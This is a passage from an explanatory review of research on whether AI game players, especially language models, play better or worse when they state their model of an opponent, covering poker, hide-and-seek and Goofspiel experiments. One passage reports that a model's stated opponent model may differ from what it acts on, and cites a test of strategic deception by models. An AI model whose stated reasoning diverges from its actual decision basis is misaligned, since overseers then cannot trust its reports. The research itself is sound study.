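# Explaining an AI System's Model of Its Opponent: Does It Help or Hurt Play?

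## What an opponent model is and three ways of explaining it

An opponent model is a player's estimate of how its opponent will act, or of what the opponent believes, knows or wants. Human poker players form such estimates, and some game-playing programs compute them. In most programs the estimate consists of numbers, such as a table of frequencies or the values inside a neural network. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also put its estimate into words. In poker, it can write that an opponent folds under pressure, and then raise with a weak hand.

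Stating its view of the opponent may help an AI system play better, because it can then base its next choice on a definite prediction. But an opponent who reads the statement learns what the system expects and which habits to drop, so it is unclear whether writing it down helps overall.

The idea of an opponent model is much older than language models. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the history of play and returns a prediction, which may concern the agent's next action, its general type ("aggressive", "defensive") or its goals and plans. The word "opponent" remains in use because much of the early work dealt with chess and similar contests. One of the simplest methods, fictitious play, dates from 1951. Each player assumes that the other will choose each action as often as it has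 so far. Some more elaborate methods keep a list of strategies the opponent might be using and update the probability of each after every move. Others are recursive, meaning that they also estimate what the opponent expects the player to do.

Recursive methods come close to what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want or intend. Fictitious play doesn't need this ability because it only counts the opponent's past actions.

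### Hide-and-seek

A very small game is enough to show how an opponent model can be useful. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, had language models play repeated hide-and-seek, known in game theory as matching pennies. In each round, a seeker and a hider pick action 0 or action 1 at the same time. The seeker gets +1 if the picks match and −1 if they differ. The hider gets the opposite, so the game is zero-sum.

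Suppose the hider picks action 1 with probability 0.7 in every round. A seeker who always picks 1 averages 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4 points a round, or 20 points over a match of 50 rounds. A seeker who always picks 0 averages −0.4. In general, if the seeker picks 1 with probability *s* and the hider picks 1 with probability *q*, the seeker's average payoff is (2*s* − 1)(2*q* − 1). A seeker who tosses a fair coin has *s* = 0.5, so the first factor is zero and the average is 0 against any hider.

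Against the 0.7 hider, the payoff rises steadily with *s*, so the seeker does best by picking 1 every time. This is the seeker's best response, meaning the action or strategy with the highest expected payoff against a given opponent strategy. If the seeker instead uses the same estimate to copy the hider's frequencies, it earns only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 a round, so a player can have a good opponent model and still gain little from it by using it badly.

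Xie and colleagues break the conversion into steps. The player uses the history of play to forecast the opponent's next pick, works out the best response to that forecast, and acts. The two picks together determine the payoff, and the finished round is added to the history. Any step can go wrong. A player may forecast well and then act on something else, or forecast badly and still win. In hide-and-seek, forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same best response, so a seeker can collect the full 0.4 with an estimate that is far off. Xie and colleagues therefore score forecasts and payoffs separately, and argue that better play does not by itself show that a system models its opponent. They also distinguish the probability that the opponent will pick 1 from the opponent's own expectation about the player. Both belong to an opponent model as defined above, but only the second is a belief that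 the opponent holds.

### Equilibrium play and adaptation

A seeker with no information about the hider can still toss the coin. If the hider tosses a coin too, neither gains by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call such a set of strategies, one per player, a Nash equilibrium, and each strategy in it an equilibrium strategy. In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average payoff against any opponent, as Hoehn (2006) explains in *The Effectiveness of Opponent Modelling in a Small Imperfect Information Game*. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, every such game has a value, which is an average payoff that one player can secure against any opponent and that the other player can prevent them from exceeding. The value of hide-and-seek is 0.

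The distance from this safe position is a strategy's exploitability: how much the strategy loses, relative to the value of the game, against an opponent who knows it and best-responds. The hider who picks 1 with probability 0.7 has an exploitability of 0.4, and the coin-tossing hider has an exploitability of 0. (Hoehn uses the word for the best responder's payoff itself, which comes to the same number here because the value is 0.)

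The best-known poker programs of the last decade aimed at low exploitability and did not try to model individual opponents. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes Libratus, which beat four top professionals at two-player Texas hold'em over 120,000 hands. It won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a forced opening bet). Libratus computed its basic strategy by playing repeatedly against itself and shifting towards the actions that would have done better. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy this produces approaches an equilibrium.

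Libratus did record which bet sizes its opponents used most each day, and overnight it computed replies to some of those sizes and added them to its strategy. The replies were meant to work against anyone, so they filled gaps in Libratus's own strategy rather than modeling particular opponents. Brown and Sandholm explain that Libratus went no further because a player who tries to exploit an opponent becomes exploitable in turn, except when using a conservative family of techniques.

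An equilibrium strategy wins at poker because many plays lose money against it, even though it isn't looking for them. The coin-tossing seeker only breaks even because neither pick in hide-and-seek is a mistake against a coin-tosser.

Pluribus, the successor for six-player poker, also beat elite professionals with a fixed strategy that did not adapt to their observed tendencies. Brown and Sandholm (2019) note in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that the theoretical guarantee does not hold with more than two players, or when one side's gain is not the other's loss. If each player works out an equilibrium independently, their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium, so the case for Pluribus rests on its results rather than on theory.

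Hoehn points out that an equilibrium strategy tends to limit a player's winnings as well as its losses, and *Learning to Play* (2026) likewise calls play that minimises exploitability conservative. Against the 0.7 hider, a player using the equilibrium strategy gives up exactly 0.4 a round in winnings.

Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, built a poker agent that tries to win this forgone money. Equilibrium-style agents treat every hand as a new encounter, but AlphaExploitem reads the record of all earlier hands against the same opponent. A neural network condenses that record into a list of numbers, which the agent uses to make its next decision. It trained against copies of itself and against hand-crafted players with typical faults, such as too much aggression or caution. In Leduc hold'em, a reduced form of poker, it won about 1.0 big blind per hand from the faulty players,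 against about 0.5 for a comparison agent trained by self-play alone. When the researchers hid the earlier hands from the trained agent, its winnings fell by about half. AlphaExploitem stayed close to equilibrium performance against strong opponents. However, its extra winnings came from hand-crafted players that never change strategy. An opponent who does change strategy can make a player's current model useless or even harmful, as Hoehn warned of poker in general.

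AlphaExploitem puts nothing into words. Any benefit from stating an opponent model therefore has to be a benefit over using one silently. Nor does adaptation strictly require an opponent model. Hoehn compared "explicit" modelling, which estimates the opponent's strategy and computes a counter to it, with "implicit" modelling, which tries out several ready-made counter-strategies and keeps whichever earns most. Explicit modelling did better in the small game that Hoehn studied, but the implicit player also adapts, and it has no description of the opponent that it could report. ("Explicit" in this older sense means that the estimate exists as a separate quantity, and has nothing to do with language.)

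### Where a language model's view of its opponent can appear

Language models are a more complicated case because the same system can hold or express a view of its opponent in several places. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides such an agent into a memory, a reasoning mechanism, and an interface through which it perceives the game and acts. It identifies planning with the opponent in mind as the central difficulty of strategy games. If a language model plays the seeker and the hider has picked action 1 in 14 of 20 rounds, an estimate near 0.7 for that action might appear in any of four places.

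The opponent model might be in the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the text of the game. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for it there in three openly available models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They recorded activations immediately before the model produced its action, then trained a probe, a simple model that predicts a known quantity from activations, to recover facts such as the opponent's true strategy. An internal belief is information that a probe can recover in this way. The term is generous, since the network may not use that information when it chooses an action.

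The estimate might also appear in the model's written reasoning before it acts. Xie and colleagues compared two response formats. In one, the model gives only its action. In the other, it first writes down the opponent's likely strategy, the opponent's next pick and its own best reply.

An AI system can also keep its opponent model in saved notes. In *Poker Arena* (2026), a test of language models at poker, the model reviews each finished hand and may rewrite a notebook that it keeps for the rest of play. Under its instructions, the notebook should contain profiles of opponents and ways to exploit them, and leave out the cards and bets of single hands. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) let agents based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet keep similar notes. One agent recorded that "Doyle folds to aggression on the turn" (the turn is the fourth shared card), later raised three times in a row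 with a poor hand, and made the opponent fold. Agents with both notes and poker advice followed a standard cautious-but-aggressive opening plan in 67% of cases, compared with 79% for agents with the advice alone. This is consistent with agents departing from a general strategy to exploit particular opponents. But the agents without notes also had no memory between hands, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of writing notes from the effect of remembering earlier hands.

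Finally, a researcher can ask the model about its opponent. Sobotka and colleagues asked each model in plain language, showing it the same history of play, and compared its answer with the probe's reading. The probe was more accurate in four of five comparisons. The four places can thus hold four different estimates, so a statement taken from one of them is weak evidence about the others.

### Three acts that share a name

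In ordinary speech, "explaining" an opponent model covers three acts with quite different consequences for play.

Private articulation means stating the opponent model where only the player can use it, such as in reasoning text or a closed notebook. Each piece of text a language model produces can depend on the text before it, so a written forecast can influence the action that follows, though whether it does in a given case has to be tested experimentally.

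A report to an outside observer is for someone who is not playing, such as a researcher, an auditor or a spectator. Lin and Hou built a screen that shows spectators each agent's notes as speech bubbles beside the poker table. They contrast this with Libratus and Pluribus, whose strategies are stored in computed tables that people cannot read. If the report never becomes part of the player's own input, it cannot change the play and is useful only for what the observer learns from it.

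Disclosure means letting the opponent see the stated opponent model or the strategy built on it. The same speech bubble becomes disclosure once it appears on the opponent's screen. In hide-and-seek, a hider who reads that the seeker is about to pick 1 can pick 0 and win the round.

An experiment on one of these acts provides only weak evidence about the other two. Showing that written forecasts raise a model's winnings does not establish what happens when the other side reads them, and a loss from disclosure is not a reason to avoid keeping private notes.

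### Where the positions part

Some argue that a system plays better when it privately states its model of the opponent, because its next choice can then follow a definite forecast. Others argue that this adds nothing, because the system has already used the information, or does harm, because a wrong statement misleads it. Sceptics about reports hold that the opponent model a system states may not be the one it acts on. Some argue that disclosing the explanation to the opponent helps the opponent, while others argue that a player loses nothing by being open if an informed opponent cannot exploit its strategy.

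The first two positions disagree about whether stating an opponent model changes play, and in which direction. This is hard to settle partly because the answer seems to vary with the AI model and the opponent. When Xie and colleagues switched from the bare format to the structured one, GPT-5.4 did better as a hider against an opponent that reasons about its rival's learning. Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, did much worse against an opponent that follows a simple rule, repeating or switching its choice based on the last result.

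To judge whether the statement is true, we have to ask both whether it describes the opponent correctly and whether it played a part in the system's choice. On the first question, Lin and Hou checked 56 of their agents' descriptions against the opponents' actual behaviour, and 55.4% pointed in the right direction, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. On the second, *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) reports a gap between what seven weak models could state and what they did. They answered 78.6% of questions correctly on a classic false-belief test, which asks where someone will look for an object that was moved behind their back, yet succeeded in only 8.3% of trials that called for strategic deception. Stronger models may act more reliably on what they can state.

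Which of the three acts has taken place depends on who reads the statement. The reader can change without the player knowing, for example when an opponent gets hold of a notebook meant to be private.

The last difference is whether the players' interests are wholly opposed. In hide-and-seek they are, and anything that helps the hider hurts the seeker by the same amount. If the rules were changed so that both players scored when their picks matched, a seeker who announced its pick would help them both. In experiments on repeated games, Akata and colleagues (2025), cited by Xie and colleagues, found that prompting a language model to predict its partner's move can improve coordination. This is still private articulation, but about a partner instead of a rival. Disclosure can even be the whole purpose of an opponent model, as in Albrecht and Stone's example of a chess tutor that models a student's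 play to show the student its weaknesses.

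## The case that writing down an opponent model improves play

A language model may play better if it privately writes down how its opponent plays, because what it writes becomes part of the text from which it chooses its next action. If it writes that its opponent folds to large bets, it can look for bets that take advantage of this, save the sentence for later hands, and compare it with what the opponent does next. An estimate that stays in the network's activations may also influence play, but the model may fail to carry it forward or act on it.

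### From estimates in numbers to estimates in words

Part of this argument predates language models. Hoehn compared explicit and implicit modelling in Kuhn poker, a game with three cards (jack, queen and king) in which each player holds one card and can bet or pass. If the second player avoids obvious blunders, two probabilities describe its whole strategy: how often it calls a bet with the queen, and how often it bets with the jack after the first player passes. Hoehn's explicit player estimated these probabilities, while the implicit player only tracked how well each of its ready-made counter-strategies did.

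Against most test opponents, the explicit player approached the best response much faster than the implicit player. Each hand it observed improved its estimate of the opponent, which it could use to evaluate every counter-strategy, whereas the implicit player learned less about the counter-strategies it wasn't using. The explicit player did not always find the best response within 200 hands, even against opponents that never changed strategy, partly because a player who folds doesn't show its card. In most cases, it still found a counter-strategy that earned more than equilibrium play. This result favours keeping a separate estimate of the opponent, whether or not anyone puts it into words.

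Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Suspicion-Agent*, moved explicit modelling into language. They had GPT-4 play Leduc hold'em, which uses two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one private card, and both share one public card. GPT-4 had no special training for the game. Instead, the researchers split each decision into written steps:

1. GPT-4 turns the state of the game into plain text.
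2. It reviews earlier games against this opponent and describes how the opponent tends to play each card.
3. From those habits and the betting so far, it gives a probability for each card the opponent might hold.
4. It lists several plans, predicts the opponent's reply to each one for each possible card, estimates its chances of winning, and picks an action.

In the fullest version, GPT-4 also describes its own habits as the opponent would see them. This matters for bluffing, because a bluff works only if the opponent believes it.

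Guo and colleagues then removed parts of the procedure. Against DMC, a program that learned the game through self-play, GPT-4 lost 72 chips over 100 games when it planned without a description of the opponent. It lost 26 when it described the opponent's habits and likely cards, and won 24 when it also considered how the opponent saw GPT-4's play. Against CFR+, a program that approximates an equilibrium strategy, the full procedure cut the loss from 89 chips to 22. GPT-4 mostly checked and called without an opponent model, but raised more often with the full procedure, for example to bluff when DMC's check suggested a weak hand.

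These results fit the argument well, but the sample is small. A player could lose up to 14 chips in a single game, so four such losses would more than account for the 50-chip difference between the two versions that described DMC. The fuller versions also had GPT-4 do more reasoning of every kind, so the gain may not come specifically from the opponent model. GPT-4 also saw the opponent's card after every game, which real poker often doesn't allow. Without that information, it lost 45 chips instead of 16 over 50 games against CFR+. The procedure also needed a capable model. GPT-3.5 followed the same steps and narrowly beat two of its four opponents, but lost heavily to the other two.

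### What the written words could do

A language model that writes a forecast before acting draws its action from *p*(action | history of play, forecast) instead of *p*(action | history of play). In hide-and-seek, a seeker that has written "the hider will pick 1 with probability 0.7" only needs to find the best reply to that probability. Without the forecast, it has to estimate the probability from the history of play and find the best reply in a single step.

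*Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman, 2023) tested how well a language model turns an opponent model into an action. Code-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, played 35 small games in which both players choose at the same time. It found the best response in 10 games when it answered directly, in 13 after seeing two solved examples, and in 17 when told to think step by step. When the two examples also spelled out each player's options, what each option was worth, and the best reply, it found the best response in all 35. The instructions stated what kind of opponent it faced, so the experiment supports writing out the calculation that follows from an opponent model but doesn't test whether code-davinci-002 could form a good opponent model from past play.

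Language models show a similar gap between knowledge and action in full-scale poker. Li, Wang and Huang (*PokerSkill*, 2026) note that models able to explain pot odds and bluffing often fail to apply the right idea when they play. They gave the models written advice from human experts, selected to fit each situation, and ruled out some poor actions. Against GTOWizard, a very strong poker program, GPT-5.5's losses fell from 132 to 57 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 204 to 80. Guidance supplied just before a decision can therefore matter a lot. However, this guidance came from experts and concerned poker in general, so the results provide little evidence about what a model gains from its own description of an opponent.

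Writing down an opponent model can also make it more stable. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, found that when language models reasoned freely about a move in Leduc hold'em, their probability estimates for the opponent's next action could range from 10% to 90% in the same situation. If the language model saves an estimate and reads it back, its next decision at least starts from that same estimate. Saved notes also condense the evidence, because one line about an opponent can summarize dozens of hands.

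A specific statement is also easier to correct. If a note reads "folds to bets on the turn" and the opponent then calls such a bet, the model can detect the conflict and revise the note. A general impression that the opponent is cautious is harder to correct because almost any play would be consistent with it.

Finally, a description of how the opponent decides may reveal where to attack. *SOM* (2026) represents an opponent's decision as a graph that runs from what the opponent observes, through intermediate steps of reasoning, to its action. With the full graph, the error in predicting the opponent fell from 43.0% to 25.3%, and the agent's win rate was 0.61, the highest of all versions tested. When the researchers loaded the finished opponent model, without retraining it, into an agent based on the much smaller Llama 3 8B, that agent's win rate rose from 0.07 to 0.31. An explicit opponent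 model can therefore help a player that did not build it. But the graph also made the predictions more accurate, so the gain can't be attributed to stating the same prediction more clearly.

### Predicting a partner before acting

Some of the most direct evidence that asking for a forecast changes behaviour comes from a game in which the players want to coordinate. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play ten rounds of Battle of the Sexes, in which two players each choose football or ballet. If both choose football, the first player gets 10 points and the second gets 7. If both choose ballet, the payoffs are reversed. If they choose differently, neither gets anything.

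GPT-4 preferred football, and its partner alternated between the two options, as people often do in this game. GPT-4 chose football every time, so the players coordinated in only half of the rounds. When the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next choice, it predicted correctly from the fifth round on. It could evidently recognise the pattern but wasn't using it to choose. When the researchers had it predict the partner's choice and think through the outcomes before choosing, it also began to alternate from the fifth round.

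GPT-4 earns 50 points over ten rounds by always choosing football, and its partner earns 35. If both alternate in step from the start, each earns 85.

Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play against GPT-4, with or without the instruction to predict first. In Battle of the Sexes, people who faced the predicting version coordinated with it more often and scored higher. The same people also played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which betraying the other player always earns more in a single round. In that game, the instruction made cooperation slightly more common but did not detectably change people's scores.

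This doesn't show that forecasts help a player win, for several reasons. The alternating partner benefits from being predictable, whereas a poker player benefits from hiding its habits. The improvement Akata and colleagues measured was also in the scores of the people playing with GPT-4, and in a zero-sum game their gain would have been GPT-4's loss. A forecast can raise a player's payoff only if the player's best action depends on what the opponent will do. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma it doesn't, because betrayal scores higher whatever the opponent does. In poker it often does, but the opponent can change its play once its habits start to cost it money.

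### Notes kept over a hundred hands

Lin and Hou tested written opponent models in 20 sessions of three-player Texas hold'em between copies of Claude Sonnet 4, with up to 100 hands in each session. In ten sessions, the agents could save notes between hands and read them later. In the other ten, the researchers told them not to create or open any files. In five sessions of each group, the researchers also gave the agents poker advice on topics such as pot odds and which hands to play.

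The agents' notes grew more elaborate as play went on. Within the first seven hands, they typically contained labels such as "aggressive player". Between hands 8 and 15, they began to include conditional predictions, for instance that an opponent who bets on the first three shared cards and then checks on the fourth probably has a weak hand. By hand 20, many also covered what the opponent thought of the agent. One agent expected its bluffs to work because an opponent knew it usually played cautiously. Agents wrote notes of about the same sophistication with or without poker advice.

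The agents also seemed to use what they wrote. In all four conditions they made ordinary bluffs, raising with weak cards in 14% to 25% of hands. Lin and Hou separately counted bluffs that an agent made because it expected that particular opponent to fold. These occurred in 18.2% of hands with both notes and advice, in 11.6% with notes alone, and never without notes. After an agent first labelled an opponent, its betting shifted about twice as much as memoryless agents' betting did at arbitrary points in a session, but a further statistical test of the shift found no significant effect (p = 0.26).

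Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for modelling opponents, but the study's design makes that conclusion hard to support. A language model graded how well each agent modelled its opponents by reading the agent's saved notes. Agents forbidden to save notes therefore all scored zero, though they may still have considered their opponents while choosing an action. A bluff counted as opponent-specific only if the agent's opponent model predicted a fold, which is hard to establish for an agent that keeps no record. Lin and Hou acknowledge that the two groups received different instructions, and suggest a further test in which agents reflect on their opponents without saving anything. Even the agents without poker advice were told to track their opponents, so the opponent models were not entirely spontaneous.

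The results also don't show that the notes helped any agent win. Agents with notes and advice followed the cautious-but-aggressive opening plan less often (67% versus 79%), which Lin and Hou interpret as deliberate exploitation of opponents. But they point out that good three-player poker involves playing many more hands than the plan recommends, so departing from it could be an improvement or a mistake.

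The chip counts are inconclusive. In sessions with advice, the final gap between the richest and poorest player averaged 45,246 chips with notes and 22,535 without, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The larger figure is also odd. The three players started with 30,000 chips in total, so the gap could exceed that only if more chips entered the game.

The main problem is that at any one table, either all three agents kept notes or none did, and a larger sample would not fix this. Any chips one player gained from its notes came from the other two, so the group's total winnings were zero with or without notes. A wider gap in winnings might mean that one agent used its notes especially well, or that another used them badly. To find out whether notes help an agent win chips, the researchers would have to seat agents with notes against agents without them.

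The notes were not very accurate either. Of the 56 opponent labels, 31 (55.4%) pointed in the right direction, where guessing would be expected to get 28. But the agents tended to use stronger wording for opponents whose play was further from the table's average (a correlation of 0.36), so they seem to have noticed that an opponent was unusual more reliably than they identified how. Since all the players were copies of the same model, there may also have been few lasting differences to find.

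### Adding an opponent model to an equilibrium strategy

If an opponent model is wrong this often, a player needs a way to limit the damage. Chen and colleagues built SAGE to start from an equilibrium strategy and depart from it only when evidence about the opponent justifies it. They tested it on DeepSeek v4 flash with extended reasoning turned off.

Before each decision, the language model receives three kinds of information. One is the action probabilities from a near-equilibrium strategy that a separate program has computed. Another is an estimate of the opponent's style, expressed as probabilities over a fixed list. For each style *z*, the estimate is

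*b*(*z*) = 0.85 *b*<sub>all</sub>(*z*) + 0.15 *b*<sub>recent</sub>(*z*),

where *b*<sub>all</sub> uses all completed games and *b*<sub>recent</sub> uses the last ten. If the full record gives a 60% chance that the opponent is "greedy" and the last ten games give 20%, the combined estimate is 54%. A statistical procedure computes these numbers, and the language model reads them as text.

The language model writes the remaining part itself. It looks at up to three similar positions from earlier games and notes possibilities it may have overlooked, such as an opponent bidding its highest card. Before acting, it checks these possibilities against the current position and the estimate of the opponent's style, and discards any that don't fit.

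Goofspiel shows how this works. Each player has bidding cards numbered 1 to 5 and can use each card once. Prize cards with the same values appear one at a time, both players bid at once, and the higher bid takes the prize. In one game the prize was 5, and the near-equilibrium strategy gave a 99% probability to bidding the 5. SAGE estimated a 94.1% chance that the opponent was "sacrificial", and a written hypothesis suggested that such an opponent would bid low on a large prize. The language model predicted that the opponent would probably spend a 1 or a 2, so it bid 2, which would leave its 5 for later if the guess was wrong. The opponent bid 1. SAGE took the prize, as it would have with a bid of 5, but kept its best card. It won the game by 14 points to 1.

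In another game, the model rejected the hypothesis that the opponent might bid low. The current prize was 4, and the only prize left after it was 2. SAGE held a 3 and a 5, while the opponent held a 3 and a 4. Bidding the 3 risked losing the larger prize to the opponent's 4, so SAGE bid the 5 and won it. In this position the 5 does at least as well as the 3 whatever the opponent bids, so a forecast of the opponent's bid could not have improved SAGE's choice.

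Chen and colleagues compared SAGE with simpler versions against six styles of opponent in each game, including an equilibrium player. They also removed SAGE's components one at a time. The figures below show the average payoff per game, then the payoff lost when each component was removed.

| Game | Plain model | Plain model with style estimate | Full SAGE | Lost without equilibrium strategy | Lost without style estimate | Lost without written hypotheses |
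|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em | 0.78 | 0.93 | 1.14 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Liar's dice | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Goofspiel | 1.44 | 2.05 | 2.74 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.27 |

The style estimate helped most in Goofspiel, where SAGE identified all six styles correctly within ten games. In liar's dice, a game of bids about hidden dice, it misidentified two of the six. For example, it mistook a conservative player for a random one and earned less as a result. In Leduc hold'em, SAGE confused two aggressive styles but still won heavily, presumably because similar replies work against both.

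SAGE could also adapt when an opponent changed style. In another Goofspiel test, the opponent switched from greedy to conservative play halfway through. After the switch, SAGE won 236 points, compared with 139 for the plain model and 92 for the near-equilibrium strategy. In the corresponding liar's dice test, however, the near-equilibrium strategy won more than SAGE overall.

This is the best evidence so far that giving a language model information about its opponent as text can increase its winnings. But the tests favoured SAGE, because the opponents used styles on its list. It did less well against some other agents. In Leduc hold'em, it won only 5 of 60 games and lost 2.97 chips per game against the same language model equipped with the equilibrium strategy alone and no separate opponent estimate. This large loss fits Brown and Sandholm's warning that trying to exploit an opponent can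 make a player exploitable.

Luck also affects the smaller numbers. SAGE won 0.5 chips per game against the near-equilibrium strategy over 60 games of Leduc hold'em. Almost all of this must be chance, because each player took each seat equally often and that strategy's exploitability is at most 0.01 chips per hand. The averages in the table cover six times as many games and are more reliable, but a contribution of 0.03 from the written hypotheses could easily be chance too.

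### More opponent talk does not mean more winnings

Chen and colleagues also ran the Suspicion-Agent procedure on DeepSeek v4 flash and counted how much text each system devoted to the opponent. In Leduc hold'em, Suspicion-Agent used about 15,300 tokens (words or parts of words) per game on the opponent, compared with 62 for the plain model, but won slightly less (0.72 chips per game, compared with 0.78). SAGE used about 900 tokens and won 1.14 chips. In Goofspiel, Suspicion-Agent wrote long analyses and had a higher payoff than the plain model, 2.25 compared with 1.44. But EMO, another system that keeps written opponent models, used nearly as many tokens on the opponent and had a payoff of only 0.02. These systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show what effect the extra text had. It does show that a detailed account of an opponent is poor evidence of good play. Whether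 the account matches what the network has computed is a separate question.

The case for writing down an opponent model is therefore strongest when the opponent has a stable habit, the model describes it correctly, and the description changes which action is best. SAGE's Goofspiel results meet all three conditions. Even there, removing the style estimate removed both the information and its written form, so the experiment doesn't show what a player gains by stating something it already knows. Xie and colleagues came closer to measuring that gain with controlled tests that changed only the response format. They found that the effect depends on the opponent and on the role the model plays.

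## The case that stating an opponent model adds nothing or makes play worse

A written forecast contains no new evidence about the opponent, because the model derives it from the history of play it already has. A model that used that history perfectly would choose the same action with or without the forecast. Writing a forecast helps only if the model would otherwise skip the calculation or get it wrong.

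Stating an opponent model can also make play worse. The AI system may commit to a wrong forecast, or the required format may displace a simple habit that was working. The system may also spend effort on the wrong part of the problem, such as describing at length an opponent it has misjudged.

Hide-and-seek shows how much a wrong forecast can hurt play. Against the 0.7 hider, a seeker earns 0.4 a round if its forecast is on the correct side of 0.5 and loses 0.4 otherwise. If the forecast is on the correct side in a fraction *c* of rounds, the seeker averages 0.4(2*c* − 1) a round. With *c* = 0.75, that is 0.2, which is better than tossing a coin. But a seeker that was already picking 1 every time, for whatever reason, would win half as much if it followed these forecasts instead.

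### Committing to a wrong opponent model

In *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, Goodman and Lucas (2020) measured this effect in Ground War, a simple real-time strategy game in which two sides move forces around a map. They tested two programs that plan by simulating the future, which requires some assumption about what the opponent will do. The evolutionary planner starts with a sequence of up to four actions, changes it at random, and keeps whichever version does best in simulation. The tree search builds a tree of possible moves and runs most of its simulations on the promising ones.

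Goodman and Lucas used hand-written rules as opponent models. These rules set, among other things, how large a numerical advantage the opponent needs before it attacks. For comparison, each planner also played with no opponent model, which in practice meant assuming the opponent would do nothing.

An accurate opponent model helped both the evolutionary planner and tree search. But when the evolutionary planner assumed an opponent that attacks only at odds of 10 to 1, it generally benefited only if the real opponent's threshold was 9 or 10. Against more aggressive opponents, it did better by assuming they would do nothing. The exception was a type of opponent with fewer kinds of move, against which any model helped. Tree search usually gained even from a very inaccurate model.

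In a tournament against varied opponents, the evolutionary planner won 57.0% of its games with no opponent model and between 51.1% and 53.9% with hand-written ones. Tree search's win rate also fell slightly, from 53.4% to about 51.6%. It did best, at 54.5%, when it modelled the opponent as another tree search.

Goodman and Lucas suspected that wrong opponent models hurt the evolutionary planner more because it plans a whole sequence of actions, and the later ones depend on moves the opponent may never make. But when they shortened its plans to a single action, badly wrong models still hurt it, so plan length explains only part of the difference.

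Neither planner put anything into words or revised its opponent model during play. Still, the results show that a wrong opponent model can be worse than none, and that the damage depends on how heavily the player relies on it. A language model relies completely on its forecast when it writes one and then works out the best reply to it. SAGE reduces this risk by starting from an equilibrium strategy.

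### When the format displaces a habit

Xie and colleagues tested the effect of the response format on language models in October 2026. Their models played hide-and-seek against six kinds of computer opponent, with 20 matches of 50 rounds for each pairing. Three of the opponents follow simple procedures:

- One picks at random with a fixed bias.
- One learns from its rewards.
- One follows "win-stay, lose-shift", repeating its pick after a win and switching after a loss.

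The other three form beliefs about the player. The level-0 opponent estimates how often the player picks each action, while the level-1 and level-2 opponents also consider that the player may be learning about them. Because Xie and colleagues ran these opponents, they knew each one's actual beliefs and the probability of its next action.

The table shows the change in the models' points per match when they wrote out their view of the opponent and their best reply before picking (the structured format) instead of giving only a pick (the action-only format). Brackets show 95% intervals.

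| Model | Opponent | Change as seeker | Change as hider |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Level 2 | +1.7 (−1.2 to 4.5) | +9.0 (3.9 to 14.1) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Level 2 | +2.1 (−1.0 to 5.4) | −1.0 (−6.9 to 5.2) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Win-stay, lose-shift | −26.8 (−30.4 to −22.9) | −31.9 (−34.0 to −29.6) |

Turning a loss into a win is worth 2 points, so GPT-5.4 won four or five more rounds per match as a hider. Its gain as a seeker could be chance. GPT-5.4 played with its built-in reasoning turned off, so it could write only in the structured fields before acting. A model that already reasons at length before each move might gain less.

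Qwen2.5-32B lost 13 to 16 more rounds per match with a written forecast, and the opponent's rule suggests a possible reason. Suppose the seeker picks 0, the hider picks 1, and the hider wins. A hider following the rule will repeat 1, so the seeker should switch to 1. The seeker then wins, which makes the hider switch to 0, so the seeker should switch again. The same reasoning works for a hider facing a seeker that follows the rule. A player in either role can therefore win every round after the first by alternating between 0 and 1, without knowing why this works.

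At least one model seems to have played almost perfectly without stating anything. In one of the two roles, Qwen2.5-72B, a larger version, scored 48 points in all 20 of its action-only matches against this opponent, which is the score for losing one round and winning 49.

The structured format adds steps at which the model can fail. Xie and colleagues found one such failure in separate records of Qwen2.5-7B playing the level-2 opponent. A seeker only has to copy its forecast, but the model's stated best reply matched the forecast in only 394 of 1,000 decisions. As a hider, it stated the correct reply to its forecast in 959 of 1,000. In both roles it always played the reply it had stated. The 32B model may have made similar mistakes against win-stay, lose-shift, but these records are not evidence that it did.

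The exact size of the Qwen2.5-32B losses is also uncertain, because the two formats come from separate runs with different prompts, software and answer-length limits. One version of the structured prompt for hiders asked for the opponent's next "hiding action", although the opponent was the seeker. That mistake might explain some of the loss as a hider, but it can't explain the loss as a seeker. The other differences might have contributed to both. The GPT-5.4 comparison is cleaner because Xie and colleagues ran it afresh and gave both formats the same list of possible opponent strategies.

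The comparisons for other sizes of Qwen2.5 are similarly imperfect, and their results follow no simple pattern. With the structured format, the 1.5B model did worse as a hider against all six opponents, by 11.9 to 23.0 points. The 7B model did worse as a seeker against all six. The 14B model's results as a hider ranged from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 21.7, depending on the opponent.

### Inferring information and using it

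To benefit from an opponent model, a player has to infer something about the opponent from past play and then use it to choose an action. A written forecast tests both abilities at once, so a bad result doesn't show which one failed. Xie and colleagues tested the two abilities separately by giving GPT-5.4 recorded histories and controlling what other information it received. The model's built-in reasoning was set to medium.

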